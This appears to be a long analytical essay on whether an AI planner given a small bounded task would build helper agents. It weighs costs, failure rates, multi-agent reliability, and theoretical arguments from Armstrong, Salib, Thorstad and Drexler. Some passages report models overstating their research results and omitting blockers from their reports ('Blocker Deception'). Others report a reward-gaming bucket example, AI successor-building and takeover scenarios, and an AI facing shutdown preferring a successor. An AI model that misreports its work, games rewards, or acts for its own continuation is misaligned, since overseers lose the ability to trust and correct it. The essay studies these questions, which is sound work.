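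A deadline limits how many times the agent can be used. If r tasks arrive each week, building takes T weeks and the need ends after D weeks, the agent can do at most r(D − T) tasks. The existing method does the rest at the usual price, so the break-even point doesn't change. Suppose the firm handles ten holidays a week in a 20-week growing season. A robot that takes three weeks to build gets 170 uses, far more than the 32 needed to break even. One that takes 17 weeks gets 30 and loses money. A robot that will be ready next month is no use to a woman who leaves on Friday. For a single long job, an agent can be faster despite the delay, for example if it takes a week to build and a week to run and the existing method takes a year.

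Cost per success is the right measure when people can recognise a failure and try again. Nobody can retry a dead tomato plant. If each chance comes only once and a success is worth V, the agent pays after

n = C₀ / ((p₁ − p₀)V + c₀ − c₁)

uses, provided the bracket is positive. With tomatoes worth $50 this gives 27 holidays. With rare orchids worth $5,000 the robot pays on the first holiday. The cost objection is therefore much stronger for errands than for bounded tasks with very high stakes. Someone trying to cure a cancer could spend a great deal on an agent that raised the chance of success by a few percentage points, even if they used it once.

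### What automatic design costs

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, measured a break-even point of this kind. Their *meta-agent*, a language model that designs agents, was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the agents it designed used the weaker GPT-3.5 to answer questions. The meta-agent began with a library of seven hand-made agents. One made the model reason before answering, another took a majority vote over several answers, and a third had several copies of the model debate. In each of 30 rounds, the meta-agent wrote a new agent, debugged it and scored it on a set of training questions. The researchers then tested the highest-scoring agent on questions that had not been used in the design process.

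They also varied what the designer saw before each attempt: all the earlier designs, only the seven hand-made ones, or the seven best so far. The scores below are percentages averaged over three runs. The DROP scores include credit for partly correct answers.

| Question set | Best hand-made agent | Designer saw everything | Designer saw the hand-made seven | Designer saw the best seven | Break-even |
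|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 | about 15,000 questions |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 | never |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 | about 15,000 questions |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 | never |

The two break-even figures apply only when the meta-agent saw the seven hand-made agents. With the other two methods, the agents it designed never recovered their design cost on any dataset. Its agents also scored lower when it saw all its earlier designs than when those designs were hidden, so this kind of meta-agent was learning little from experience.

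MGSM has no break-even point, even though its improvement is the largest in the table. The designed agent answered 1.35 times as many questions correctly as the hand-made one (51.8 against 38.4), so it must have cost at least 1.35 times as much to run per question. On MMLU, the designed agent answered only 1.08 times as many questions correctly, but there is a break-even point, so its running cost per question must have been less than 8% higher. Whether an agent can repay its design cost therefore depends on how much it raises running costs as well as how much it improves accuracy.

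That verdict on MGSM depends on measuring cost per correct answer. El and colleagues note that their analysis best suits fields where users can reliably check answers, discard wrong ones and pay for another attempt. If no second attempt is possible, the accuracy gain of 13.4 percentage points eventually repays the design cost when a correct answer is worth more than about seven and a half times the extra cost per question.

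The agents in this study are programs that take a question, call a language model and return an answer. They don't do practical tasks such as ordering paperclips or looking after plants. The study compared its method with the best of seven simple agents, but the dispute over agent-building plans needs a comparison with a plan that does the task directly. The study also counts the hand-made agents as free to design, although people had spent time on them. This makes the break-even point too high for a buyer who would otherwise have to start from nothing.

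Most people with a bounded task have fewer than 15,000 instances of it, so the result gives the sceptics some support. But much of the design cost came from testing, because thirty rounds on 128 training questions require 3,840 trial answers before the agent does any useful work. A designer that skips the testing can cost far less.

*MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) presents a system that takes a description of a type of task, such as developing software, and designs a team of agents for it in one go. The system arranges the agents as a finite-state machine, the structure that planning researchers use for compact controllers, but here a language model does the work in each state and another call to the model decides which state comes next. A final step merges overlapping states. The researchers compared the system with AutoAgents, an earlier system that designs a new team for every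 case, and with MetaGPT, a hand-designed team. They measured cost in tokens, which companies charge for.

On six software tasks, AutoAgents used 19,832 tokens on design and 32,448 on the work, while MetaAgent used 5,378 and 42,374. AutoAgents, which designs for each case, therefore used about 4,500 more tokens in total. On five machine learning tasks it used about 16,700 more. (These differences are calculated from the design and work figures, since two of the printed totals differ slightly from their sums.) The hand-made team used no tokens on design, but it used 60,237 on the software tasks, more than either of the other two systems.

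AutoAgents, which designs for each task separately, uses about 8,700 tokens per task, including design. MetaAgent designs once for a whole type of task, which takes 5,378 tokens, and then uses about 7,100 per task. AutoAgents therefore uses fewer tokens for a single task, but MetaAgent uses fewer in total from the fourth task onwards. On a set of software tasks, MetaAgent's programs passed 85% of the checks, compared with 35% for the hand-made team's and 20% for AutoAgents'. Per check passed, MetaAgent uses the fewest tokens of the three, even for a single task.

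The two studies' break-even points, one task and 15,000 questions, are far apart. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but together they show that the work of designing an agent varies widely, from a few thousand tokens of instructions to thousands of trial runs. Performance also depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 both to design the team and to run it, the team scored zero on four of the five machine learning tasks. With GPT-4o in both roles, it scored at least 0.68 out of 1 on all five.

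### What agents cost to run

An agent that is cheap to build may still have a high c₁. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) gives a rare comparison between an agent and a model that only writes a script. Eight models each wrote ten scripts for each of three molecular simulation requests, 240 in all. The researchers ran an agentic version, which could call tools and work over several turns, only once per request because it used so many more tokens.

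Most of those tokens came from rereading, because on each turn the model processes its instructions and everything that has happened so far. If every turn adds the same amount of text, a ten-turn job reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times that amount, while a single-turn job reads it once. Companies charge less for text that their systems have recently processed, which reduces the extra cost but doesn't eliminate it. In *AlphaLab* (2026), existing models ran research projects of about 50 experiments, and their output was only 1–2% as long as their input. The models cost $120 to $200 per project, or $3 to $4 per experiment, excluding the hardware that ran the experiments. These amounts are low for research but would be high for a small task such as ordering paperclips.

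Adding more agents often raises the cost further. *ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of software work by agents, warns that coordination can multiply token use without a matching gain in quality. It estimates model and human labour costs separately, then adds them, because the ratio between them varies widely. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) ran automatically designed multi-agent workflows with a single agent. For workflows designed by one method, AFlow, this cut the average input on DROP from 4,003 tokens to 1,084, but on a set of programming problems only from 2,863 to 2,597. Switching to a leaner design method, OneFlow, cut the input on the programming problems to 488 tokens, even with several agents.

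Using more tokens sometimes improves answers, so a fair test gives each system the same token budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) ran such a test on questions that require several facts. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 100 thinking tokens, a chain of agents got 46% right and a single agent got 33%. At 1,000 tokens the single agent led by 55% to 51%, and it stayed ahead at larger budgets. These budgets are approximate because the study found the provider's reported token counts unreliable.

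One apparent exception is a competition on managing industrial equipment, in which single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) attributes this to the mix of tasks, since the single agents had received the kind that needs the most tokens. The teams still took the longest to finish.

So under the formula, a script is usually the better choice for a task that a short script can do. c₀ is so small that an agent could save almost nothing, and the agent's running cost makes the bracket negative even if the agent is free to obtain.

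### Copying a mind that already exists

The reader who told Armstrong that humans find it hard to create subagents implied that C₀ is enormous. Armstrong replied that people would do much better if they could copy their brains and modify them at will, which would make C₀ small. Copying is now ordinary practice with AI models. A developer pays to train a model once, has already spent that money whichever plan the planner returns, and can start another instance for almost nothing. With C₀ close to zero, the agent is worth using even once if c₁/p₁ is less than c₀/p₀.

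The reader's proposed defence, keeping the AI away from its own source code, doesn't help much against this kind of copying. A program can start another instance of a commercial model without access to the model's code by sending a request to the company that hosts it, as the script in Veedrac's story does. Blocking such requests means controlling accounts, payments and network access.

A planner that copies itself gets an agent no more capable than it is. If the planner could already do the work, it gains only extra workers, or an agent that stays on the job after the planner has finished. Copying saves the cost of training a new agent, but each copy still costs money to run, just as a duplicated engineer would not need to be educated again but would still need a salary.

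Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun shows how much AI agents can do when many work at once. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Sumner, its creator, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors Bun had. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes porting 535,496 lines in 11 days, with up to about 64 instances of Anthropic's Claude working at the same time.

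Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the old code, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the new code, two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. When an error kept recurring, he had Claude edit the loop that produced it. He used about 50 such loops, so the work involved designing scaffolds as well as launching agents. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

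The bill would have been about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he had early access to the model. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand. On those figures, the agents were cheaper if an engineer costs more than $55,000 a year, not counting Sumner's own time or the 19 known faults that the port introduced and the team later fixed.

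Very little of that bill went toward building agents from scratch. Sumner notes that he would have had to write his own scaffold if Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had not already been able to run such loops. Nearly all the cost was c₁, which was worth paying even though the agents were used only once. The delay objection also fails here, because the agents finished in less than two weeks.

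However, the human port was never a real option. Sumner says the team would not have stopped other work for a year, and would instead have kept fixing the old bugs one by one. Cheap agents can also change which tasks people attempt. Anthropic says that moving a million lines of code to a new language used to take four years and cost $3 million to $4 million, and now costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team can delete a failed attempt and start again, so cost per success is a reasonable measure for this kind of work.

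### Rebuilding a scaffold

GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot assistant comes closer to building an agent. Jovanović (2026) explains in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that this software is a scaffold, the program that runs coding agents, and that several Microsoft programming products depend on it. Coding agents did the rewrite, and the new version ran at least three times as fast in GitHub's tests.

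The Rust version of the GitHub Copilot runtime has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14 and a half weeks. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, puts the AI bill at around $120,000, plus roughly three weeks of work by Stephen Toub, the lead engineer. Toub thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. His account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. Jovanović points out that colleagues built some of the connecting software and reviewed the code, although GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team merged 128 separate sets of changes while continuing to release new versions.

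A company whose customers use the scaffold every day could easily recover the $120,000, but a planner with one request for paperclips never could. Even with AI doing most of the programming, a production-quality scaffold took over three months to build, which is too long for a task due tomorrow. But the planner would have no reason to build one on that scale. It could write a short loop on top of Claude Code or Copilot, as Sumner did.

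These rewrites were also unusually easy to specify. Engineer's Codex observes that the old program shows the agents what the new one should do, although the agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. Bun also came with tests that make over a million checks. Someone designing a new kind of agent has no old version to copy and may have trouble telling whether the new one is any better. The cost of these rewrites is therefore a poor guide to the cost of inventing a scaffold.

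### Training something new

In the same reply, Armstrong also imagined modifying brains at will. People already change what a model does by giving it different instructions, which is cheap, but instructions can only draw on abilities the model has. Making a more capable model usually means training it, and the evidence on training is more favourable to the sceptics.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on whether models can invent a better way to train models. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The researchers chose two models that had not been trained on the paper describing it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and cut off their internet access. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time on specialised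 AI chips, worth thousands of dollars. It had to devise a training method that improved on a strong existing one, and carry out the whole process from first idea to final analysis.

Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain when the two were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous assessment gives it 35%, but the method slowed training a great deal. The gain also seems to have come from copying techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a person would have had to check everything. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data came closer but still fell short, which suggests that both having a research idea and carrying it out were difficult.

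In terms of the formula, these models had a substantial C₀ but increased p₁ very little. More computing power might have helped, but the experiment gives no reason to think that a few more days of research would reliably produce a better model.

Training is easier when the method already exists or the goal is easy to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a brief prompt, chose the training settings and chips for Luna and ran the script that trained it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults in a model, such as deceiving or flattering users. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents' best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who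 had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

Those agents could check their progress against public tests. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but reports two case studies in which they failed at more open-ended research. A planner could therefore propose adapting an existing model to a well-defined job at moderate cost. That might well be worthwhile for a firm with thousands of similar tasks. But the result would be a better specialist, and the alarming version of the claim requires a much more capable general agent.

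The cost objection is strongest against training a new general AI for one task. It also holds against designing a scaffold when the job is small or the design is elaborate and needs a lot of testing, but a simple loop around a good model can save more than it costs on one large job. If the agent already exists, the only cost is running it, and that rules it out mainly when a script or a quick purchase would do.

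That makes the sceptics' defence weaker than they may want. Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast, so inventing better training methods may not stay expensive. Companies also pay for training whether or not a planner recommends it, because they can spread the cost over millions of users. Once they release a stronger model, a planner with a single errand can propose launching it for little more than the cost of running it.

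## The risk that the built agent spoils the task

An agent that takes almost no resources to launch can still be a bad choice, because it may ruin the task. It may fail, or misread the goal and spend two weeks watering the wrong plants. It may also do damage, for instance by leaving a tap running. A planner whose only goal is to keep the tomatoes alive therefore has a reason to avoid such agents, even if it has no concern for human safety.

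Let p_a be the chance of success with the agent, p_d the chance of success with the direct plan and V the value of the task. Let q be the chance that the agent does harm and L the size of that harm. The agent is the better choice when

p_a·V − q·L > p_d·V,

or equivalently when q < (p_a − p_d)·V / L. If the direct plan can do harm too, q·L stands for the extra harm that the agent brings.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tomatoes are worth $50 and the tray of water keeps them alive 85% of the time, which makes the tray worth $42.50. A household agent that controls the taps raises the survival rate to 97%, or $48.50, but has a 1% chance of causing a $2,000 flood, so it is worth 48.50 − 20 = $28.50. A more capable agent also has the owner's email account and bank card. It keeps the plants alive 99.5% of the time and makes serious mistakes half as often, but its mistakes cost $10,000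 because it has more access. It is worth 49.75 − 50 = −$0.25, which makes it the worst of the three options even though it is better at growing tomatoes and more careful than the first agent.

For the tray, even a perfect agent could add only $7.50, while the damage an agent could do grows with everything it can reach. If the plants are orchids worth $5,000, the order reverses and the second agent becomes the best choice. Like the cost objection, this one is strongest for small tasks that a direct plan already does well.

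A planner may also leave some of the harm out of its calculation. The flood costs the owner $2,000, but a planner that scores only the tomatoes ignores that loss. If the water reaches the pots, any damage to the tomatoes is already counted in p_a. With L at zero, the first agent beats the tray by $48.50 to $42.50, so the planner recommends the agent. Self-interest, if a planner has any, therefore protects the task but not the kitchen.

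Even a planner that counts all the harm may misjudge how likely it is. The first agent is worth using only if q is below 0.3%, and the planner would need about 1,000 runs without an accident to be 95% confident that q is that low. An agent that many people already use might have such a record, but a new one built for this holiday has none. The planner would have to rely on its own judgement, and the models in Epoch AI's research experiment overstated the results of their own work.

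### Failures that leave a second chance

An unreliable agent may still be worth trying if its failures are harmless. Suppose the planner tries the agent first and, if it fails, uses the tray. The tray works as often as before unless the agent has killed the plants, which happens with probability d. The overall chance of success is p_a + (1 − p_a − d)·p_d, which is better than p_d alone when

d < p_a(1 − p_d) / p_d.

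An agent that succeeds only 30% of the time passes this test if it kills the plants in fewer than 5.3% of cases. The calculation leaves out the time the first attempt takes, and it holds only if the planner learns of the failure soon enough.

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, a LessWrong post, makes a broader argument from irreversible mistakes. It responds to the AI researcher Stuart Russell's warning that a system optimising for some variables will often push the others to extreme values, including ones people care about. The post argues that this warning assumes the system knows its environment perfectly. A very intelligent system that knew its knowledge was incomplete would avoid steps it could not undo and would focus on learning at first. Such a planner would presumably hesitate to release an agent it could not call back.

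One commenter objected that the post never shows why caution would be optimal. Another pointed out that learning can itself require drastic action, such as using a large share of the Earth's resources to build a bigger telescope. The second objection matters here because a planner short of information might build an agent to gather more. The author also concedes that a weaker system might not be cautious at first, and doubts that the argument makes human survival any more likely.

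### Small errors over many steps

Long jobs give an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A three-step plan with the same error rate succeeds about 97% of the time. To complete 100 steps nine times out of ten, the agent must fail on no more than about one step in 950.

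This arithmetic counts against any long plan, and the tray has the advantage because its plan is short. A fixed list of 100 steps with the same error rate does no better than the agent, and probably does worse in practice because it has no way to detect mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs anything. If the agent makes an error with probability e at each of n steps, and catches and repairs a fraction c of its errors, it succeeds with probability

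(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of error, catching nine errors in ten raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. This is one reason the errors that might crash the paperclip script need not crash a better program.

Another remedy is to have several agents do each step and accept the majority answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a design of this sort to increase reliability without improving the individual agents. If three agents each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of steps, and a 100-step task succeeds 97% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a fifth of each agent's errors are ones that all three make together, the task's success rate falls to about 80%, and adding more copies barely helps.

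A commenter on the post about caution suggested a third approach, borrowed from reliable web services. Each agent works in a short session and then forgets everything, so mistakes cannot build up in its memory. The commenter claimed that most embedded systems, the computers inside products such as cars and routers, fail because mistakes build up in this way. Another commenter doubted that most valuable work can be divided into pieces small enough for such short sessions.

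All these remedies depend on the error being noticed, or at least outvoted. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. Users may then not know to try something else, as they would after a crash. Other models that were shown both the final answers and the correct ones still sometimes disagreed about the cause of a failure.

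### Obstacles that agents do not report

An agent can also know that something has gone wrong and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) disclosed that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models, covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

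The new models still scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

For a planner that delegates, an unreported obstacle can be worse than a failure. A planner that knows the agent never found the valve can still fall back on the tray, but if the agent reports only that it has finished, the planner does nothing and the plants die. The finding also shows that a planner cannot assume a newer agent will report more reliably. Instructions are an easy remedy, but whoever launches the agent has to include them, and a planner that writes its own scaffold may not know to do so.

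### Measured failures of teams

Delegation often means several agents working together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines more than 200 records of attempted tasks from seven multi-agent frameworks that used GPT-4o and Claude 3. Between 41% and 86.7% of attempts failed, depending on the system. The paper sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the design of the system, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the results.

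*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to 1,642 records and describes how errors spread in these systems. One agent's output becomes the next agent's input, so an unchecked mistake can pass down the whole chain. A team can also fail when every agent does its own job correctly, so the combined result has to be checked as well. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly warns that interaction between agents can make familiar failures more common and create new ones.

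Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not solve the problem, because even organisations of very capable people can fail badly if their structure is flawed. That may be right, but their failure rates come from models that are now old, and those rates do not show how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, and tested 260 combinations of model, team design and task set. In the *separate* design, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the *coordinator* design, one agent assigns the work and checks it. In the *debate* design, agents discuss the task until they agree. The *mixed* design combines a coordinator with some discussion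 among the agents. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst team designs.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | +57% (separate) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% (separate) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% (separate) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (separate) | −19.2% (coordinator) |
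| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (mixed) | −14.9% (separate) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (mixed) | −70.0% (separate) |

The average change across all teams and task sets was −0.3%, so on these tasks a planner that chose a team design at random would have gained nothing on average. The command-line and software results are the least certain because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

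Records of individual attempts suggest why the results vary so much. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, which took only a moment to find, and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could read company filings while others studied regulation and operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings.

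Extra agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, so a planner that could do most of the job itself has the least to gain from a team.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in the separate design but only 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. Agents in the separate design succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average, against 46.6% for single agents, so they failed about 1.2 times as often. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error growth no longer had a statistically significant effect on performance.

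The study is limited evidence for the sceptics. It holds the computing budget fixed, whereas a planner with a valuable task might pay for more. Its models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best of late 2026, although the ranking of team designs held up on newer models that the researchers had not used to fit their predictions. The study gives a good reason not to build a large team where one agent would do. But because it compares one agent with several, and deliberately uses tasks that models do badly without repeated interaction, it cannot show how often a direct plan beats an agent.

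### Agents that check one another

The usual reply to these failure rates is that agents can check each other's work. Sumner's port of Bun used reviewers without access to the writer's reasoning, and Cogentic's reviewers treated every step as wrong until shown otherwise. Both projects succeeded at a scale that would have been hopeless if errors had accumulated. Both also had a large test suite or a formal proof to check against, which is firmer than opinion.

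Checking can go wrong when agents rely mainly on one another's opinions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which teams of agents estimated probabilities for market questions. In the first, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the second, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found real evidence. In the third, agents that were supposed to reach a consensus settled near the midpoint.

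These individual cases do not show how common such failures are, but they suggest that a planner gains more from reviewers that judge the work separately and can test it than from a discussion that ends when everyone agrees.

### Trusting a cleverer successor

More fundamentally, a planner cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than itself will do. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's exact moves without being able to play as well as it does, so a person who relies on the program has to trust that its moves will be good without knowing what they will be. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied the corresponding problem for AI systems that build better ones in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). The paper is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than oneself.

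In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle in an idealised version of the problem. They imagined an agent that acts only after proving, within a fixed system of mathematical reasoning T, that the action serves its goal, and asked whether it could approve a successor that follows the same rule. A design that can do this is said to *tile*, because it can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor.

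The builder cannot approve a successor, even an exact copy of itself, by reasoning that the successor will act only if T proves that the action is good, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be good. The builder has to establish the second premise within T. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any statement S, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if T can already prove S. The builder can therefore establish the premise for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is good. It cannot do this in advance for every action, because it does not yet know what its successor will do.

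The builder can get round the obstacle by using a stronger system that assumes T is reliable. It can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only agents that use a weaker system than T, and each later generation loses another level. This is a serious problem for an AI meant to improve itself indefinitely. It matters much less for a bounded task, because a planner that builds only one agent needs only one extra level of trust. Later work used probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and can come to trust its own future estimates.

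The obstacle also applies to an agent that carries on by itself. An agent that cannot prove that a copy will reason reliably cannot prove that it will do so itself tomorrow either. So the result gives no reason to prefer working for a week to launching a copy that works for a week, though it may favour a plan such as the tray, which leaves no decisions for later. Present-day models also act without waiting for proofs. For them, the theory suggests that a builder may be unable to rule out harm completely, but it does not show how large q is.

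### An AI's own alignment problem

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib gives a less mathematical reason for an AI to distrust what it builds. He accepts the standard argument that people should fear AI systems more capable than themselves because it is hard to give such systems the right goals, and he applies it to an AI that is considering building a more capable successor or turning itself into one. In his simplest example, a paperclip-making AI builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The new system starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on, and the maker is too weak to stop it.

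Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If the goal is "maximise the paperclips that *I* make", a successor with that goal will try to maximise the paperclips it makes itself, which makes it a rival. Salib expects AI systems to have such self-centred goals by default, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

The maker's real goal may also differ from the one its training rewarded. Salib imagines an AI that earns rewards for making paperclips by bending metal and comes to value the bending. A stronger successor with the same rewards might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. It would make more paperclips, but its maker would consider it a failure. He cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys in places where keys were scarce. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every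 key, although half were useless. An AI could not easily pass on its true goals directly, because they would be spread across billions of numerical settings that it might be no better at reading than people are.

One reply is that the AI could make exact copies of itself, which would share its goals. Salib concedes that this might work, but adds that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members want, and that copies with self-centred goals would compete. Competition is not a problem for many bounded tasks. If the goal is for these tomatoes to be alive on Sunday week, it makes no difference which copy waters them. However, if the planner has misread the request, an exact copy will share the mistake.

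Salib thinks an AI's behaviour will depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger of self-improvement, improving itself and aligning its successors. He expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest, so an AI would be able to build a stronger successor but unwilling to do so until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off temporarily at around human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

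The opposing view is that greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI risk, concludes that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can. Critics of Salib's paper note that many improvements carry little risk to an AI's goals, such as faster processors, narrow tools or temporary copies deleted after use. Salib agrees that better hardware is relatively safe, though he thinks a very large increase in speed could change what a system values.

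Human behavior fits Salib's argument poorly, since people understand the danger and still build more capable AI. Salib suggests that competition may explain this, and that AIs might find it easier than people do to cooperate and hold back. But nearly every AI would have to hold back, because if 99 in 100 refuse to build a successor, the remaining one can still build it. An AI that expects people to shut it down may also decide that an unreliable successor is better than none. There is little direct evidence so far. GPT-5.6 Sol trained Luna, but Luna is a smaller model and so doesn't pose the kind of threat Salib describes.

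His argument is weakest for the small tasks that started the dispute, because it concerns AIs with lasting goals that a stronger successor could permanently frustrate. A planner that only has to deliver paperclips by tomorrow needs the agent to stay on the task for a day, and loses nothing if the agent turns to something else afterward. The short deadline that makes the request look harmless therefore also removes most of the planner's reason to fear the agent. The model in Veedrac's story has no goals of its own to protect.

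## What planners aim for and where they stop

The plan a planner returns depends on what its goal rewards and how far it searches. These are independent, since a planner with a limited goal may search exhaustively for the best way to meet it, and one with an unlimited goal may stop at the first decent plan it finds. Sceptics who doubt that a planner would choose to build an agent appeal to both limited goals and limited searches, often without separating them, but the two protect against different things and fail in different circumstances.

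### Goals that count costs

Suppose ordering a box of paperclips online succeeds with probability 0.97, and adding an agent that tracks the delivery and reorders if the box goes astray raises this to 0.999. A planner that scores plans only on the probability of success adds the agent whatever it costs. A planner that values success at $100 and subtracts costs pays at most $2.90 for the agent, because the extra 0.029 probability of success is worth 0.029 × $100.

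Success is worth $100 and the direct order has a 3% chance of failure, so no improvement can be worth more than $3. In general, if the direct plan succeeds with probability p_d and success is worth V, a planner that counts costs will never spend more than (1 − p_d)V on improving it. A second agent that watches the first and raises the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth nine cents, but a planner that considers only probability will add it, and then a third.

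A maximiser asked for a fixed number of paperclips, such as ten, may keep working after it has made them. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong points out that it may still "obsessively count the ones it has already", because it can never be completely certain that it has ten and another count always raises the probability a little. It would have a reason to stop if its goal also included a penalty for effort.

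The $2.90 limit applies only to costs in the planner's score, because the planner ignores any others, as with the flooded kitchen.

A faulty score does not always favour agents, though, because the easiest way to raise it may not involve one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a system whose designers rewarded it for seeing few unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. This plan is useless to a gardener, but it raises the score directly and with very little effort.

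Thorstad, a philosopher, mainly disputes the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful. He separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In a planner's score, such concerns act as further penalties, which can rule out building an agent even when it would clearly yield more paperclips.

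People who worry about misaligned AI doubt that a planner will have those concerns, or will weigh them heavily enough. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely. But an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned too, and he thinks pessimists need to argue that the errors will be large enough to outweigh a catastrophe. For a bounded task, much smaller errors matter, because a planner that undervalues the owner's kitchen by a few hundred dollars may launch an agent it should have rejected.

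### Drexler on bounded tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case that acquiring extra capability for a bounded goal is wasteful. He starts from a condition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence, that the agent's final goals concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and applying more intelligence to the sentence does not widen that goal. Drexler argues that in a task with limited scope and duration, gathering resources or improving oneself for the long term uses up resources and brings no net benefit. For example, a factory that opens next month cannot help make paperclips that are due tomorrow.

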